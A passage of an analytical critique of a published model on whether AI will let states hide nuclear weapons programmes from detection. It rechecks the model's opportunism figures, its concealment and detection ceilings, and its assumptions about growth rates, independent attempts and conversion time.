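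The opportunism figures do not quite follow from the printed settings either. Recalculating R gives about 1.34 instead of 1.44 for the extreme scenario, and 0.42 instead of 0.36 for the Disruptive one. The published numbers fit if the hazard rises twice as steeply as the article states. The probability in the extreme scenario would still be 74 per cent, so this makes little difference to the argument.

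The ceilings matter more. Concealment can reach 120 points, while detection can reach only 59 without the moonshot and 82 with it, so concealment eventually overtakes detection in every scenario. Even the most reassuring result depends on the ten-year cutoff. With the published settings, concealment in Limited AI would overtake moonshot detection about four months later. The sensitivity test uses concealment ceilings from 100 to 140, all well above the best detection score, so it doesn't cover the possibility that physical limits keep detection ahead.

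That world is quite possible for nuclear weapons. AI may help a state design better centrifuges, but the state still has to build them, supply them with uranium and run them long enough to produce the material for a bomb. The model's fastest scenario takes its growth rate from improvements in AI's general capabilities, but those improvements don't show that states are getting better at hiding an enrichment plant. Using that rate seems more reasonable for warhead design, but a state also needs the fissile material.

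Allison and Herzog acknowledge that treating attempts as independent is another simplification. A secret programme in one country could prompt its neighbours to start their own. If attempts came in clusters, the same R would mean a lower chance of at least one undetected attempt but a higher chance of several at once.

The model also has no input for conversion time. It counts an undetected attempt the same way whether the bomb takes two years or twelve, and it applies the chance of detection only once. But a longer programme gives others more opportunities to find it. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of discovering a programme in each year it ran, a five-year programme would escape discovery 59 per cent of the time and a two-year programme 81 per cent. AI could therefore help a state avoid discovery by shortening the work, even if it did not make the programme harder to detect in any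 given year.
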